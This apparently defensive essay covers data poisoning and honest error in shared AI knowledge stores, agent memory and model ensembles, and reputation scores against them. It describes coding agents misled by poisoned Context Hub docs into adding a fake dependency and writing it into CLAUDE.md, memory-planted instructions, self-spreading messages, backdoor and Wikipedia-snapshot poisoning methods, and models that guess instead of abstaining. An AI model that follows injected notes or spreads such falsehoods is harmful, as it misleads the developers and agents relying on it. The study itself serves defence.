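# Data Poisoning in Crowd-Sourced AI Knowledge Networks and Reputation as a Defence

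## What is a crowd-sourced AI knowledge network, and how does bad data enter it?

A crowd-sourced AI knowledge network is a set of AI models, software agents or people that contribute knowledge for the others to use. People were already sharing knowledge this way on Wikipedia and on question-and-answer sites, where thousands of strangers copy a fix written by one programmer. Language models now draw on pooled material when they answer questions, and agents (language models that carry out tasks by running programs, searching and editing files) have begun to leave notes for one another. A false contribution can mislead many readers who know nothing about its author. One proposed defence is reputation, where the network records how accurate each contributor has been and weights their later contributions accordingly.

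### The cycle and its three forms

Knowledge moves through these networks in a cycle. A source, which can be any person, agent, model or organisation that contributes, submits an entry, which is a single item such as a note, document, answer or rating. The network stores the entry or combines it with others. Other members read the result and act on it, and some of them then write down what they did or learnt as a new entry. This last step means that a member misled by a false entry can become the source of further false entries, whereas misled readers of a library book leave the book unchanged.

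The most literal form of network is a shared store, a database that agents search while they work. When an agent meets an unfamiliar error message, it queries the database, and the software around the agent adds the best-matching entries to the model's input before the model answers. This step is called retrieval. Mozilla.ai's cq, an open project through which coding agents share what they have learnt, is one example of a shared store, and the internal memories of many company systems are another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes agents that share persistent memory and influence one another's reasoning through it. Reading from a store does not change the model, so deleting a false entry keeps it from agents that search later, but does not undo what other agents have already done with it.

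Some networks are teams of models that pool their answers. Each model answers the same question, and a rule combines the answers into one. The rule may be a majority vote, a vote that gives some members more weight, or a further model that reads all the answers and writes its own. In some designs, the members also read each other's answers and revise their own before the vote. An entry in this kind of network is an answer, and it may last only a few seconds. A bad member does harm by swinging the vote or by persuading other members to change their answers.

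Joint training incorporates contributions into the model itself by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until that output fits the training examples. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a central server averages into the common model. In a looser form of joint training, many people supply documents or ratings and one developer trains a model on them. After training, a false entry is no longer a separate item in the model that somebody could find and delete.

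### Poisoning, honest error and prompt injection

Data poisoning is the deliberate contribution of false or harmful data to make the models that use it go wrong. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) first defines poisoning more narrowly, as something that happens during training. He distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the parameters directly, for example by sending harmful updates during joint training. But he also counts retrieval systems among the places where poison can enter. This wider sense is the useful one for knowledge networks, because a bad note can do damage as soon as an agent looks it up, with no training in between.

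An honest error is a false entry contributed without intent to deceive. An agent may misread a log, try a fix on one machine and report that it works on all of them, or fill a gap in its knowledge with a guess. The resulting note can match a poisoner's note word for word, and readers of the store cannot see the intent behind either one.

Intent still matters when designing a defence. A poisoner may adapt to avoid detection and open new accounts when its score falls, whereas a source that makes honest mistakes does neither. A defence that copes well with mistakes can therefore fail against a poisoner, and an experiment with randomly wrong agents is weak evidence of how well a defence handles deliberate poisoning.

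Prompt injection puts instructions to a model in text that should contain only information. It works because a language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues sort the risks to multi-agent systems into nine categories and list injection and memory poisoning separately. The distinction is useful in practice because a filter that looks for commands will let through a note that gives the wrong default value for a setting but contains no command.

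Data poisoning and prompt injection overlap. An attacker can store an injected instruction as an entry, and every agent that retrieves the entry will read it. An injection can also cause an honest agent to write false entries, which then carry that agent's good reputation. Among coding agents the distinction is already unclear, because most useful notes are advice about what to do. A harmful recommendation may count as a false fact or a disguised instruction depending on how it is worded.

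### What attackers want

Some attackers want to make a model perform worse overall. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 research demonstration on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose. Poisoned training samples changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients, by an average of about 93%. No real patient was at risk. This kind of attack is comparatively easy to notice because a routine accuracy test would reveal such large and widespread errors.

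An attacker who wants one false answer leaves everything else intact. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives the example of a medical assistant whose advice is excellent except on a single condition. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is even harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or situation appears. In one experiment, 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant one. Both attacks barely change the average accuracy of a model or a source, which is a problem for any defence that relies on averages.

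Commercial promotion is the most ordinary motive. Companies already try to shape their online material so that AI systems will mention their products. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told the Australian advertising trade publication AdNews that this is functionally similar to what poisoning groups do, and that the same act "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign". Fifty glowing but technically accurate entries about one product can also skew a recommendation, and an accuracy check would pass them all.

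### Both kinds of bad data in practice

People now organise openly to poison AI models. TechRadar describes a movement whose members want to feed future models enough corrupted material to make them less useful, partly in protest against companies that scrape creative work. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group on the subject, created in January, had 46,000 followers. Its best-known success began with posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after being bitten by a 205-year-old vice president. For some time afterwards, DuckDuckGo's AI summary gave this false cause and date of death to people who asked whether the president was dead. The error appears to have since disappeared.

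The summary kept the claim but dropped the absurd details that would have warned a human reader. The posts probably reached the model through retrieval, since new posts seldom reach a model through training so quickly. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the group was clearly satire. People can therefore disagree about whether there was any intent to deceive, even when they can see the posts.

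One temporary mistake by one search engine is modest evidence of harm. Ford considers such attacks "pretty effective" and thinks they need little published material on a topic. TechRadar stresses that AI companies filter and review their training data, which makes a commercial model considerably harder to poison than one misleading web page would suggest. Both views can be right if an attack's success depends on the number of competing documents. Thousands of accurate documents contradict a false claim about a famous event, but there may be none to contradict one about an obscure question. TechRadar adds that the narrower systems of hospitals and banks often rely on smaller datasets with fewer checks. A shared store of technical notes looks more like those systems than like the open web.

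The INSS memorandum describes two more cases from outside the laboratory. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed it racist and inflammatory material. Within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, it was producing Holocaust denial and Microsoft had to shut it down. Tay was a crude knowledge network in which any user could be a source and, as far as is publicly known, a user's record did not affect how their input was treated.

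The other case is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation with more than 180 fraudulent news websites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian one. Hershkovitz concludes that the operation successfully poisons AI training data, which somewhat overstates his evidence. He shows that the links appear in a source developers use to train their models, and that popular chatbots gave no warning when people asked about the network's material. He does not show how training on those links affected any model, and elsewhere in the memorandum he describes attacks on the training of deployed language models as largely theoretical.

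Developers often train AI models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich showed that a false edit made shortly before a snapshot can remain in that copy even after volunteers remove it from the live site. They conservatively estimated that at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents could be poisoned this way. They also estimated that poisoning 0.01% of a large web dataset would cost about $60.

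Honest error needs no campaign at all. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts factual questions to models in fields that include law, health and software engineering, and leaves them free to decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is therefore a share of the responses that were not correct, rather than of all answers, and measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. In the autumn of 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported far higher rates in November for two new OpenAI models at maximum effort, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

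Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the remaining 40 falsely; at 11%, four or five. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so ignorance does not explain the gap. A model can answer many questions correctly and still be bad at recognising which ones it can't answer. In a knowledge network, such a model would contribute many good entries, but its false ones would cluster on the obscure points where other members most need help.

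These rates show that even a network with no attackers would collect false entries from some of the most capable models available. The share of false notes could differ from these rates because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy, and the test measures what a model can recall, while a coding agent can often run the code and see what happens.

### A hundred coding agents

The rest of this discussion uses a simple example. A hundred coding agents with different owners share one store. Each writes ten notes about software libraries, error messages and settings it has encountered, so the store holds a thousand notes. Ninety-nine agents are honest. The hundredth contributes ten false notes that look plausible to the other agents, perhaps because its owner wants to harm them or because it runs on a model that guesses.

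The hundredth agent's notes make only 1% of the store false, but agents retrieve just the few notes that match their current problem. If the hundredth agent is the only one to have written about a particular library, every note they find on it will be false. Honest agents also make mistakes. If 2% of their notes are wrong, they add about twenty false notes, twice as many as the bad source, but these are spread so thinly that no single agent stands out.

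Checking all thousand notes would repeat much of the work that the store exists to save. With a score for each source, the network can check a sample of the source's notes and apply the result to everything else the source has written or will write. This is worthwhile as long as past accuracy is a fair guide to the rest.

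## How does a bad entry spread once it is inside?

Suppose one of the hundredth agent's ten false notes recommends a nonexistent setting for a little-used library. Another agent may retrieve the note and act on it. That agent may then copy the advice into its own lasting memory or its project's settings, or write a new note that repeats the advice without citing its source. Agents that know the claim only from reading it may also confirm it.

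### Retrieval and the Context Hub test

Retrieval seems to be the strongest of these routes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built networks of six agents that exchange messages, keep private memories and search a shared simulated web. One agent promotes a made-up claim, for instance that a real pop group has a new member who does not exist, and the other five are honest. In a version with the small open model Qwen3-8B, the researchers switched these channels on and off. The honest agents accepted the claims 85% of the time with search alone, 27.5% with conversation alone and 6.6% with private memory alone. The last figure is little more than the 4.1% that the model accepts with no outside information.

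Changing the search engine did not help, as acceptance stayed between 82.7% and 84.4% across nine search methods. Acceptance reached 88% when only one of ten results was a false article. The other nine pages did not contradict it, because its subject did not exist and nobody else had written about it. A false note on a little-used library is also unlikely to be contradicted, because little else has been written about the library.

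Context Hub is an open-source registry, introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that gives coding agents community-written documentation for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Contributors submit documents and maintainers merge them. *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (Mickey Shmueli, 2026) describes a March 2026 test of what a coding agent does with a poisoned document after maintainers have merged it. Shmueli built two poisoned guides on a local machine and served them through Context Hub's own software, so they never entered the live registry. Shmueli develops a rival product that accepts no community contributions, and so had a commercial interest in the result.

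One guide covered Plaid, a service for connecting bank accounts, and the other covered Stripe, a better-known payment service. Each presented a non-existent software package as a required dependency and included a request for the agent to record it in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Three Anthropic models each built a project 40 times per API, for a total of 240 isolated runs. A script then searched the resulting files for the package.

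| Model | API | Used the false dependency | Warned about it | Wrote it into project settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Haiku | Stripe | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 53% | 48% | 58% |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Opus | Plaid | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus | Stripe | 0% | 23% | 38% |

In some sessions, Sonnet warned the developer that the package looked suspicious but still listed it among the project's requirements. Opus never added it to the requirements or the code, but in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs it wrote the package into CLAUDE.md. Developers usually store that file with the rest of the project, so later developers and agents inherit the false rule without searching Context Hub.

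These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because every model in the test was instructed to consult Context Hub and follow the setup steps in the documentation. The test also left out the maintainers, who might have rejected the guides. The two guides differed in structure, which makes the gap between Plaid and Stripe hard to interpret. Anthropic has also released newer versions of Sonnet and Opus since the test. Even so, a network that checked only for harmful code would have counted all 40 Opus runs on Stripe as safe.

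### Memory, rewriting and confirmation

An agent's private memory is like a settings file that only that agent reads. Memory software saves material at the end of a session and puts what seems relevant into the model's input at the start of a later one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five such systems. The researchers placed one malicious instruction in one document or message that an agent read during its first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary office, travel and banking tasks. They planted an instruction rather than a false fact, but memory software receives both as text.

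Four of the systems saved some version of the instruction in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, extracts facts from a session and saved it in 61%. Retrieval differed more between systems, with Graphiti retrieving the instruction in 33% of later sessions and A-MEM in 90%. Depending on the system, the agent later carried out the instruction at least once in 15% to 46% of runs. When the memory already held about fifty unrelated conversations, retrieval fell in every system. The instruction then had no later effect in Letta, but it still took effect in 45% of runs in Memora.

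The same experiment tracked new entries separately from the original. An agent that has followed a bad instruction may save a record of what it did, and this record contains the instruction. Of the sessions that retrieved the instruction, between 18% and 40% retrieved one of these derived entries, usually alongside the original. When another model had tuned the wording to make the instruction more effective, the range rose to between 37% and 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like an established requirement.

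Rewriting can also change what a message says. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that included a request to pass them on. The researchers sent these messages down chains of agents, wiping the agents' working context between meetings, and each agent retold the message in its own words. A message about American dominance kept spreading but ended as a remark about the agents' operating system. The messages that survived intact usually included a request for verbatim copying. A false technical note probably needs no such request, since a wrong default value is short enough to survive repeated paraphrasing.

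Confirmations make an entry look better supported without adding evidence. If five agents read the false note, find it plausible and mark it as helpful, all five confirmations rest on the same note. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades to this kind of repetition and to agents treating each other's output as a premise and storing it unchecked.

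In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition competes with first-hand evidence. Five agents each saw part of a story about people moving an object between containers, and together they had seen enough to work out where it ended up. Across 120 stories and three models, a majority identified the right location in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest. Two agents had seen the final move, and when one of them lied about it, the figure fell to 14.2%, even though the other told the truth. By the last round, the remaining agents endorsed the false account in 70.7% of their statements and the true one in 25.4%.

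In a further test with GPT-5.5, the false witness testified once and left before the discussion, but honest agents went on relaying the false testimony. A correct majority formed in 31% of runs, compared with 78% when the witness left without giving any evidence.

Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the story. These agents rarely endorsed either account, so agents that only read do not necessarily confirm what they read. False majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. The observers could make the group more cautious without helping it identify which witness was right.

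### A reproduction number for false entries

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that one case causes. In a shared store, the cases are false entries, and a new case is an entry that somebody derives from an existing one:

R = readers × share who adopt × share of adopters who write a derived entry.

Suppose 20 agents read each false entry and half of them adopt it. If 1 in 20 adopters then writes a new false entry, R, the average number of new false entries each one leads to, is 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. The falsehood eventually stops spreading, and the expected total, counting the original, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 entries. If 1 in 5 adopters writes one, R is 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2, and each generation is on average twice as large as the one before. After five generations the store holds an average of 63 false entries. The generations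 keep growing until adoption falls to a quarter, where R is 20 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.

A defence therefore does not have to stop every reader from adopting a false entry. In this example, cutting adoption by a little more than half turns a growing cascade into a shrinking one, and requiring agents to test a claim before they write it up has the same effect. But R does not measure damage. Even at an R of 0.5, if ten agents adopt the original note, about twenty adopt the falsehood in total, and one of them might be running a hospital's software.

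The formula does not include intent, so an honest mistake spreads as far as a lie with the same number of readers and the same rates of adoption and rewriting. However, a poisoner can raise these numbers by choosing a topic that many agents look up or wording that they are likely to copy.

Measured values fall on both sides of the threshold. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that, in a simulated population of assistants with shared files, agents infected early on each passed the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold in terms of meetings. If a message passes on with probability p at each meeting, the number of carriers tends to grow when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents. When carriers held the message in a file that the software loads into every session, it passed on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings would be enough.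 When they held it in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, so they would need about six. Most failures to pass on a message held in an ordinary file occurred because the carrier never mentioned it.

The simple formula leaves out a lot, including chance and uneven readership. With an R of 2 and twenty independent readers per note, nearly one falsehood in five still dies out by chance. Real readership also varies widely. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that a few agents did most of the spreading, usually through one widely shared file, which kept infecting readers long after its author last touched it. An average R can therefore describe a store in which most false notes have no readers and one has hundreds.

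Agents that run on the same model tend to fall for the same note. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists such shared causes of failure, along with repeated contacts and limited capacity, as reasons to estimate R separately for each deployment. Copies of a falsehood also compete for readers. If a search returns only three notes, a fourth copy gains few new readers. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models harmful skills in a library that coding agents share, has to assume that this competition is slight and that every harmful skill has a single parent. A model could also underestimate the spread by ignoring how copies reinforce each other. Yu and colleagues found that acceptance generally rose with the number of false articles in one set of search results.

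The formula also does not account for recovery. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) sorts agents into those that have not encountered a claim, those that have received it, those that repeat it as true, and those that reject it and still hold the evidence against it. An agent that loses this evidence, for example when its software trims its memory, can accept the claim again.

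Finally, it matters where an error starts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derive a version of R that takes account of a network's wiring:

R ≈ β × ρ(A) / δ.

Here β is the probability that one agent's output leads a neighbour to adopt the error, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The factor ρ(A), the spectral radius of the table of connections, measures how strongly those connections can amplify a signal. It is larger in densely linked networks. In teams with one supervising agent and several workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of the team in one software framework and 16% in another. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern for hallucinations, which spread quickly from central agents and often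 stayed contained when they arose at the edge of the network.

### Planted claims and honest errors in groups of agents

Yu and colleagues ran the largest recent test with deliberate falsehoods, using 540 made-up claims and ten models. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim lay between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message which others. The average was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for the open model Qwen3-32B. When answering alone, none of the ten models accepted more than 9.1% of the claims. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, and the smallest of the four Qwen models was the least likely to accept a claim. The ability of the model promoting the claims may also matter. When the weak Qwen3-8B promoted a sample of 100 claims to agents running on Claude Opus 5, only 10% accepted.

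In a test with two small models, the researchers silenced the lying agent at the fifth round but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance of its false claims had changed by less than one percentage point. This shows that stored articles and memories can sustain a false belief after its source stops publishing. It does not show a self-sustaining cascade (an R above 1), in which each victim's article recruits the next victim. Agents could publish articles supporting claims they had accepted, but acceptance also stayed high in runs where honest agents published nothing. The liar had also published an article in every round before it was silenced, and only six agents shared the web.

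Xie and colleagues tested how an honest error spreads by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in teams built with six popular frameworks. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. The notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust, so the experiment is strong evidence about how teams relay an error but weak evidence about how readily an agent would believe an ordinary note.

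*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested a more everyday situation, in which three agents debated a question and some had read a false passage, but none was meant to deceive. The false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, whereas irrelevant text typically lowered it by at most 6. When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among agents that never communicated. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate, because the misinformed agent persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it.

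The other agents adopted that agent's answer no more often than any other dissenter's, but it dissented far more often. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate recovered up to 24 points compared with voting for two of the three models. Discussion can evidently restore a correct answer that most agents have lost, but it can also lead the group to abandon one that most still hold.

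Warning the agents helped considerably in two of these experiments but only slightly in a third. Becker and colleagues told agents that their extra information might be unreliable and recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to their agents' instructions, and the messages stopped spreading almost entirely. Yu and colleagues reminded agents to think independently and judge the evidence, which lowered acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. The difference may be that a message demanding to be copied looks odd to an agent that knows what to look for, while an article about a new product looks like any other.

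Crowded networks also seem harder to infect than the small groups in most of these tests. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved their messages from private conversations to a simulated social network, unrelated posts diluted the messages and agents trusted them less. Messages that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread there. They also searched the records of Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at infection, none very successful.

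### Recalling an entry and what agents derived from it

If someone tests the hundredth agent's note and finds it false, deleting it would not fix a project whose settings already contain the advice. It also would not help readers of a second note in which an honest agent has repeated the advice in its own words. That second note carries the honest agent's name and reputation, so a search for everything the hundredth agent contributed would miss it.

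To trace a bad entry's spread, the network needs provenance, a record of who contributed each entry and what it was derived from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for agents, keeps four fields for each memory: the agent that created it, the channel through which it arrived, that agent's trust score at the time, and every later change. With these fields, an operator can isolate everything one agent has written. The fields alone don't connect a new entry to the older one its author had just read, so the software also has to save, with every new entry, a list of the entries that were in the model's input when it wrote.

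With such links, the network can trace forward from the false note. If 20 agents retrieved it and each contributed ten notes, the network needs to check at most 200 notes instead of all thousand in the store. Any that repeat the falsehood become new starting points for the search. The links show only which notes might be affected, because an agent may read an entry and ignore it. With ordinary wording, the agents in tests by Yang and colleagues acted on the planted instruction in roughly a quarter or fewer of the sessions that retrieved it.

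An error is easier to trace when the record links individual claims rather than whole messages. Xie and colleagues split every message into single claims and link each claim to those that support or contradict it. They mainly use this graph to stop errors as messages are passed on, and it kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A team that kept its message logs could also rebuild the graph from them and trace an error afterwards.

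Some links between a memory and the action it causes cannot be recorded from the agent's side. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that many frameworks insert memories into the model's input automatically. Because the agent makes no visible request, a monitor that watches only its requests can record the harmful action but not the memory behind it. The framework itself has to log the memories it inserts.

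How well recall works depends on how the falsehood is stored. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which researchers added 30 harmful entries to an agent's memory and tried seven ways of cleaning it. They scored each method on removing the harmful entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the harm from coming back, so that doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64. But when a harmful directive sat inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, every automatic method short of destroying the memory failed. Deleting the directive also deleted the true fact beside it, so a person has to separate the two.

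A recall should also reach the agents that have already read the falsehood. After the lying agent in their networks went silent, Yu and colleagues published articles refuting its claims, and the share of agents that accepted them fell from 84.4% to 57.1%. When a correction was sent directly to every honest agent, 27.8% of agents still accepted the claims. A network that logs retrievals can identify which agents read a false claim and send them the correction without waiting for them to search again. However, correcting agents does not remove the claim from a model that has already trained on it.

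## How does an accuracy-based reputation score work?

Provenance links can show that the hundredth agent wrote a false note. A reputation score lets the network use that fact to set a level of trust for the agent's other nine notes before anyone has tested them.

The network first observes an outcome, for instance when an agent follows the advice in a note and its program still fails. It adds the result to the note author's record, then converts the record into a weight. Finally, it acts on the weight by ranking the author's notes lower in searches, counting the author's votes for less, or excluding the author.

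Agents may not use reputation scores effectively unless they are told how. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of deals while one secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Each agent scored the others after every game and saw its own scores in the next one. The scores exposed the saboteur within a few games, but by themselves they did not significantly raise the share of games that ended in agreement. That share rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the instructions also explained how to use the scores. A shared store can avoid this problem by ranking notes in its own software before any agent reads them.

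### Counting successes and failures

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online marketplaces that designers of agent networks still use. The record consists of two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. Each good result adds 1 to α and each bad result adds 1 to β. The score is

α ÷ (α + β).

A source with seven successes and one failure has α = 8 and β = 2, so it scores 0.8. Both counts start at 1, as if every source already had one success and one failure. An unrated source therefore scores 0.5, and a source with a single success scores 2/3 instead of 1.

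The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of the source's true accuracy is given its record. The curve narrows as results accumulate, so a longer record gives a more precise estimate. A source with counts of 8 and 2 and a source with counts of 80 and 20 both score 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

A half-right note can add 0.5 to both the good and bad counts, and an important test can add more than a trivial one. Jøsang and Ismail also discount each rating by the rater's own reputation. Under their formula, praise from a rater with three good results and no bad ones counts half as much as praise from a fully trusted rater, and praise from an unknown rater counts for nothing.

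Sources change, so old results should gradually lose influence. In the original system, the network multiplies its tallies of good and bad results by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before it adds a new result. Jøsang and Ismail tried this on a source with 25 good results followed by 25 bad ones. With a factor of 1, which keeps every result at full weight, the score ends at 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven bad results. But this factor also discounts good results, so their tally never exceeds ten and even a flawless source cannot score above 11/12.

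Cairn, a platform on which agents rate tools, data sources and one another, uses a recent version of this score. Its designers, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, let evidence decay with time, so that each result loses half its influence every three days. They also pull the score towards 0.5 when evidence is thin, which statisticians call shrinkage:

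score = c × α ÷ (α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n ÷ (n + 3).

Here n is the amount of evidence that has not yet decayed, and c is the network's confidence in it. Suppose an unknown source receives one rating, and it is the worst possible. Its counts become α = 1 and β = 2, so the Beta mean is 1/3. With n = 1, c = 1/4, and the score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.458. A single hostile or mistaken rater can barely lower a newcomer's score, and a single friendly rater can raise it only to 0.542.

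The table applies the same formulas to longer records, assuming that all the checks are recent.

| Record | Share correct | Beta mean | Score with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 wrong | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 10 wrong | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 9 of 10 right | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 98 of 100 right | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

If testers check all ten of the hundredth agent's notes, its score falls to 0.18. After nine days without a new rating, only an eighth of that evidence still counts, and the score is back at 0.44. Fast decay makes sense for a web service that failed last week and has since recovered, but it is a poor fit for a store under attack, because a poisoner can regain most of its standing by waiting.

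### From accuracy to voting power

A team of models that pools its answers has to decide how many votes each member's accuracy is worth. Nitzan and Paroush solved this problem in 1982 for questions with two equally likely answers. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the result: if the sources err independently and the network knows the probability p that each one is right, the rule with the fewest errors is a vote in which each source has the weight

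w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The fraction gives the odds that the source is right, so this method is called log-odds voting. A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. A source that guesses at random has a weight of zero. A source that is right 20% of the time has a weight of about −1.4, so its vote counts against the answer it supports.

Suppose two sources with an accuracy of 0.9 answer yes and three with an accuracy of 0.2 answer no. A simple majority picks no. Under log-odds voting, yes wins with a total of 4.4 against −4.2 for no. The odds in favour of yes are 9 × 9 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 5,184 to 1. Without the three bad sources, the odds would be only 81 to 1. A source that is usually wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is usually right, provided its accuracy score is correct.

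With log-odds weights, each additional source with an accuracy of 0.2 that answers no makes yes more likely. If the weight were the accuracy itself, ten such sources answering no would outweigh the two good sources by 2.0 to 1.8, and the wrong answer would win.

Excluding low-scoring sources can discard useful information, as a simulation in Kallas's *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) illustrates. He simulated 100 sensors that each read a two-state system correctly 80% of the time. Attackers controlled 46 of them and reversed every report those 46 sent. A central computer scored each sensor over four rounds by its agreement with a provisional majority, then took a new majority without the low scorers. This reduced the error rate from 27.5% to 19.8%. A finer score, which also took account of how strongly the other reports in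 each round supported or contradicted a sensor, reduced it to 13.8%. Kallas notes that if the computer could identify the hostile sensors, it could reverse their reports and cancel the attack entirely.

Reversal works only while the liar is consistent. A poisoner who learns that the network is reversing its answers can start telling the truth, and the network will then reject correct answers. It also works less well when there are more than two possible answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, apply log-odds voting to language models with the weight

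w = ln(p × m ÷ (1 − p)),

where m is the number of other candidate answers and a source that errs is equally likely to choose any of them. With four candidates, an accuracy of 0.2 gives a weight of only −0.3, because learning that one answer is probably wrong still leaves three. With ten candidates the weight is positive, since a source that is right 20% of the time now does better than chance. A false note about a software setting is closer to this situation. Knowing that its author is unreliable does not tell a reader which value is correct.

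Rozza and colleagues tested their method on 1,560 questions with nine small models. Weighting the models raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points compared with treating them equally. The gain from weighting depends on how much the members differ in accuracy, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a simple majority is the best rule when all of them are equally accurate.

The network has to estimate p from a limited number of checks. A source that has passed its only check has an observed accuracy of 100%, which gives it an infinite weight and lets it outvote everyone else. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed accuracy minus one half, which can never exceed 0.5. Another option is to replace p with the mean of the Beta score. The log-odds weight then becomes ln(α ÷ β), so one success gives a source a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7.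 Rozza and colleagues limit their estimates of p to between 0.02 and 0.98.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to satisfy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which uses the same weights for language models, states that they are optimal only when errors are independent. Suppose three sources with an accuracy of 0.8 run on the same model and always give the same answer. Log-odds voting treats their agreement as odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1. A fourth, independent source with an accuracy of 0.95 gives the opposite answer, with odds of 19 to 1. The network should accept the fourth source's answer, but the formula picks the answer from the three copies.

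### Learning from each mistake

Log-odds voting also assumes that a source's accuracy stays the same, but a poisoner can be accurate for months and then start lying. The multiplicative-weights method makes neither assumption. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes it as an idea that researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered repeatedly.

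Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the network picks one source at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows its answer. Once the truth is known, the network multiplies the weight of every source that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a penalty of at most 1/2. At η = 1/2, each mistake halves a source's weight. If there are N sources and the best of them makes L errors, then

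expected errors of the network ≤ (1 + η) × L + ln N ÷ η.

With 100 sources, a best source that makes 10 errors and η = 1/2, the bound is 1.5 × 10 + 4.6 ÷ 0.5, or about 24 errors. The bound is the same for a hundred questions or a million, and it holds even if the other 99 sources are hostile, coordinate their lies and know all the current weights.

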